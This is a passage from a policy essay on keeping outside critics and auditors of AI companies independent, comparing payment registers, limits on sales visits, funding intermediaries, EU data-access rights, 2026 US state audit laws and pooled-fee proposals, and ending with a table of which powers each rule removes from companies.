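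People often ignore disclosure rules even where they clearly apply. In 2018 Arunesh Mathur, Arvind Narayanan and Marshini Chetty found that only about 10% of the YouTube and Pinterest posts they studied containing commission-earning links disclosed the commercial relationship. The economists Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler estimated that 96% of sponsored posts on Twitter were undisclosed, though they had to infer which unlabelled posts were sponsored. In Europe, where the law is different, the European Commission reported in 2024 that 97% of the influencers it checked published commercial content but only one in five consistently disclosed it.

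Nobody appears to have measured how often AI companies' ambassadors disclose their role. They may disclose it more often than ordinary influencers disclose their ties, because the title carries some prestige and Anthropic lets its ambassadors put it on their CVs and profiles. A researcher could study this fairly easily by finding people who list the role publicly, collecting their posts about Claude, and counting how many mention the connection in the post itself. The sample would miss ambassadors who never list the role, so the result would probably overstate the rate of disclosure.

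## Rules meant to keep funded or admitted outsiders independent

Researchers found many of the undisclosed payments to doctors because US law makes drug companies report them. Readers can look up a consulting fee in the Open Payments database even if the doctor forgot or chose not to mention it in her paper. Other rules try to change who gives the money, who chooses the recipient or who provides access to the records.

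### Public registers

A register addresses hidden ties by making the payer, rather than the recipient, report them. Doctors can dispute mistakes in Open Payments, but drug companies can still pay whomever they choose.

Publishing the payments has done little to reduce them. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda, 2021) followed payments connected with 16 diabetes drugs to about 50,000 doctors. Some states already had disclosure laws when the national database went online, so the researchers could compare them with states where the information was new. Disclosure reduced monthly payments by an average of 2%. The fall was smaller among the doctors who had received the most, and payments rose for 14% of doctor-drug pairs.

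The evidence on prescribing comes from older state laws and is mixed. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, Caleb Alexander and Kavita Nair (2012) found that disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on whether doctors switched patients to cheaper generics. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) found that prescriptions in three classes of drugs fell in Massachusetts, relative to neighbouring states, after a 2009 law. But Massachusetts restricted gifts at the same time, so disclosure may not explain the whole drop.

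The register has been more valuable as a source of evidence. Without it, DeJong and colleagues could not have matched lunches to prescriptions, and the debate over whether small gifts influence doctors would still rest mostly on doctors' own judgments of whether they are influenced.

AI companies publish no such list. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals share a database of competing interests, which could stop an author from declaring a grant in one paper and forgetting it in the next. A register that the companies had to fill in would reveal more, because it could include every fellow, grantee and recipient of credits or early access. Some benefits, such as an invitation to test an unreleased model, have no price, but the company could still list them with their dates.

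A company could keep a gift off the register by giving it through a foundation or calling it a customer discount. The register would also leave out applicants the company turned down, so readers could learn little from it about how the company makes its selections.

### Limits on contact

Some American teaching hospitals restricted sales visits by drug companies. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Ian Larkin, Desmond Ang and colleagues, 2017) covers 19 that did so between 2006 and 2011. It compares more than 16 million prescriptions, written before and after the restrictions by 2,126 doctors at these hospitals and 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere.

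Before the restrictions, a drug promoted by sales representatives had an average market share of 19.3%. The restrictions were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, or about 9% of that share, and a gain of 0.84 points for unpromoted drugs. Hospitals that tightened their rules may also have made other reforms, so the restrictions may not explain the whole change. The result is still much clearer than any found for disclosure.

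The details of the policy mattered. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that restricted gifts, limited representatives' access to the buildings and had a way to enforce the rules. It changed significantly at only one of the eight hospitals whose policies lacked at least one of these parts. Hospitals also have trouble policing contact elsewhere, so representatives can replace a visit with a video call or a conversation at a conference.

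A university could adopt similar rules for AI companies without a new law or the companies' agreement. It might accept free subscriptions centrally, so that no department or student club owed a company a favour, and stop paid student representatives from recruiting in lectures. These rules suit promotion better than research, because a doctor can read about a drug without meeting a salesman, but an embedded evaluator would learn much less about Anthropic without talking to its engineers.

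### Intermediaries

When a company funds researchers through an intermediary that decides who receives the money, it has less power to select its critics. The researchers also have less reason to feel grateful to the company, because it didn't choose them.

The Health Effects Institute has worked this way since 1980. It studies the health effects of air pollution, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its main safeguard, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, is having a research committee and a review committee that work independently of the sponsors and of each other. The sponsors therefore neither pick the recipients nor judge the finished work.

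The institute has published results that its industrial sponsors had reason to dislike. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The institute commissioned an independent team to reanalyse the data, and reported in 2000 that the original findings held up. A body captured by its sponsors would have tried to avoid such a result, though one case is not enough to rule out that carmakers have influenced the institute's choice of subjects.

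AI companies have recently tried something similar in mathematics. In October 2026, a month after the Fields medallists' complaint, the Simons Foundation, which funds science and mathematics, announced a partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the three will commit $15 million in money and resources to help mathematicians assess research produced with AI and develop standards for reviewing it. OpenAI has pledged $5 million, and the announcements do not specify how much each of the other two will contribute.

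The foundation will oversee the awards through a proposal process, so the companies apparently do not pick the recipients. This matters because the mathematicians may be judging the sponsors' own work. OpenAI's online collection of AI-produced mathematics held 719 manuscripts in mid-October, after OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Some of the 719 had no computer-checked proof, and OpenAI warned that these might contain mistakes.

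The partnership gives weaker protection than the Health Effects Institute does, for two reasons. First, OpenAI and Anthropic will supply AI tools and computing to researchers whom the foundation supports, so a mathematician could get her grant from the foundation and still need OpenAI's model to finish her project. Second, the corporate sponsors largely share an interest in having mathematicians take AI's results seriously. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors, carmakers and an environmental regulator, often want different things, so each has a reason to object if the other interferes.

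A company can also keep its influence over an intermediary by controlling how long the money lasts. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the trust holds the members' contracts, and that Meta cannot dismiss a member without the agreement of separate trustees. But the board still needs Meta to top up the trust, so the arrangement protects individual members better than it protects the board itself.

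### Legal rights to data

An intermediary can distribute money to researchers but cannot give them access to a company's records. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

To get data that is not public, a researcher applies to a national regulator instead of the platform. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose her funding. She must also show that the data is necessary and proportionate for studying risks to society in the EU, and commit to publishing her results free of charge. If the platform does not have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, the platform can ask the regulator to change the request, but it must propose an alternative. The regulator then decides.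 The researchers in Meta's 2020 election study had nobody to appeal to when Meta refused them data.

This part of the law took effect on 29 October 2025, two days after Bak-Coleman and colleagues called it an "essential first step" whose effectiveness remained to be seen. They also warned that slow or faulty data, which had undermined Social Science One, could become a recurring problem. A regulator can order a platform to hand over data, but may be no better able than the researcher to tell whether half the users are missing from it.

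The right to public data is older, and its early history is discouraging. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to request such data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers. The law evidently has some force, but the fine came two years after the Commission opened its case, too late for a researcher who wanted to study a particular election.

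The Act is also an imperfect fit for AI. Researchers can use it to study a chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, it would be more useful to a psychologist studying how ChatGPT affects its users than to an engineer examining a model still in training.

A different EU law, the AI Act, goes further by letting the Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. These experts resemble the bank supervisors in Dario Amodei's comparison more closely than METR does. But they work for a regulator and must protect confidential information, so the law does not give them a right to publish whatever they find.

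To protect privacy, Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend "clean rooms", secure rooms where researchers can analyse sensitive data but not take it away. A board with no competing interests would decide who could enter. They also suggest that governments could require companies to release internal research after a fixed period, or at least to disclose which experiments they had run. They acknowledge that companies might respond by doing less research.

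### The new state laws on auditors

Illinois, California, Connecticut and Virginia passed laws in 2026 about outsiders who check AI companies' safety work. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Virginia's law only commissions a study of whether such checks would be feasible and useful. Of the other three, only the Illinois law requires a company to be checked.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. This improves on the voluntary arrangements of 2026, under which Anthropic could refuse METR's individual requests.

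The company still chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot make the fee depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether millions of dollars' worth of free tokens would count. The audit rules do not stop a company from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's safety rules, which mainly require it to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Since the company writes the plan, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed it even if the plan was weak.

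The company must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but may first redact whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive the redacted version. The Act gives them no clear right to the full text, although it exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests. An Illinois official who wanted an auditor's full findings might therefore have little more success than the British MPs who asked Anthropic for METR's full report.

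Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) object in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law. The companies would have had more reason to oppose it if they could not choose their auditor, though their support does not make the law weak.

California's law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", or verifiers, which assess the risks of AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues write that verifiers must be designated by 2028, but the deadline in the statute is for the agency's procedures and criteria.

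The agency must consider whether a verifier manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. A verifier may accept payment from that company at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The state can withdraw a verifier's designation if a conflict impairs its independence. But no company has to hire a verifier, and the law gives verifiers no right to enter a company. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will have a say in who qualifies to assess them.

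Connecticut's pilot, in section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), runs from October 2027 to March 2031. OLR (2026), the legislature's research office, explains that the state may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the measurements and targets it would use. The state can revoke approval if a verifier's process proves misleading or if a verified model causes a harm that reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

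The pilot gives AI companies a reason to take part, because they may be able to use their verification as evidence in their defence if someone sues over an injury or property damage. A company loses this benefit if it misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required, and it cannot use the evidence against the state's own enforcement actions. These limits are sensible, but the benefit also makes lenient verifiers attractive. If companies can choose among five verifiers, a company could get its model verified by the most lenient one even if the other four would fail it.

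Connecticut must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. By then officials may know how many companies joined, but probably not whether verification prevented any rare, serious harm.

Congress has considered stronger measures. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to have federally licensed verifiers assess them every six months. A separate draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would make it harder for a company to punish a verifier in court, but the company could still hire a different one next time.

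### Who should hire the auditor

Credit rating agencies show the risk of letting companies choose and pay their own assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the investments they were selling. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another, and the agencies gave high ratings to investments built on risky mortgages. The agencies had an incentive to please the banks even without a bonus for each good rating, because they wanted repeat business. The Illinois and California rules against payment by result would not remove that incentive.

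Kalkar and colleagues propose instead that AI companies be required to pay into a shared fund, with fees based on their size and the work involved. A separate administrator would choose and pay the verifiers. A company could object that a verifier was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it could not pick a replacement. If the company refused to provide information, an arbitrator would settle the dispute. Verifiers would receive the same fee however many faults they found, and could not sell advice to the companies they assessed. Several of the paper's authors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that evaluate AI and might bid for the fund's money.

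*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested a similar idea with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

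This is the best evidence for any of these remedies, because the researchers chose by lottery which factories had the new system. But they made several changes at once, and the repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the pool. Checking an auditor's opinion that a model is unlikely to escape its developer's control would also be much harder than having a second inspector measure smoke from the same chimney.

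Companies could still try to influence a pooled fund by lobbying over its budget or accusing every strict verifier of bias. The fund would also do little for critics whose questions fall outside an official assessment, because under the proposal lawmakers decide which risks need checking and verifiers test against set requirements. For example, a sociologist who wanted to study OpenAI's influence on universities would need other funding.

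Cooling-off periods address a different incentive, the hope of a job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a waiting period for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit roles. An engineer leaving Anthropic could not immediately audit it, nor could an auditor go straight from reporting on Anthropic to a job there. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, and it proposes standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable audit.

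A waiting period makes a future job less valuable as a reward, but a company can still hint that it will be hiring in a year's time. The period also reduces the number of eligible auditors, which matters in a small profession. If a third of the people able to audit a company had worked there recently, excluding them might make audits worse. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and such rules would restrict those organizations' staff. The audit rules in Illinois contain no waiting period, though California's agency could add one to its criteria.

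### Which conditions the rules secure

In the table below, "yes" means that a rule removes a power from the company. The last row counts only laws that protect outsiders who study an AI developer without working for a regulator. It leaves out the Simons partnership because it is voluntary, the EU's official experts because they work for a regulator, and the Digital Services Act because it covers large online services, not model development. Current law does not stop an AI company from choosing such outsiders, paying them or ending the relationship. It partly protects access and publication, but only for auditors in Illinois from 2028.

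| Rule or proposal | Who chooses the critic | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can block publication | Who can end the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment register, US medicine | No | No, but the public can see | No | No | No |
| Limits on sales visits, US hospitals | No | Partly, by restricting gifts | No | No | No |
| Simons partnership | Yes | Partly | No | Not known | Partly |
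| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Experts under the EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | No | No | Mostly | Partly | No |
| California's designated verifiers | No | No | No | No | No |
| Connecticut's pilot, from October 2027 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cooling-off periods (proposed) | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Pooled fees (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
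| **Current law, for independent critics of AI developers** | **No** | **No** | **Partly, from 2028** | **Partly, from 2028** | **No** |
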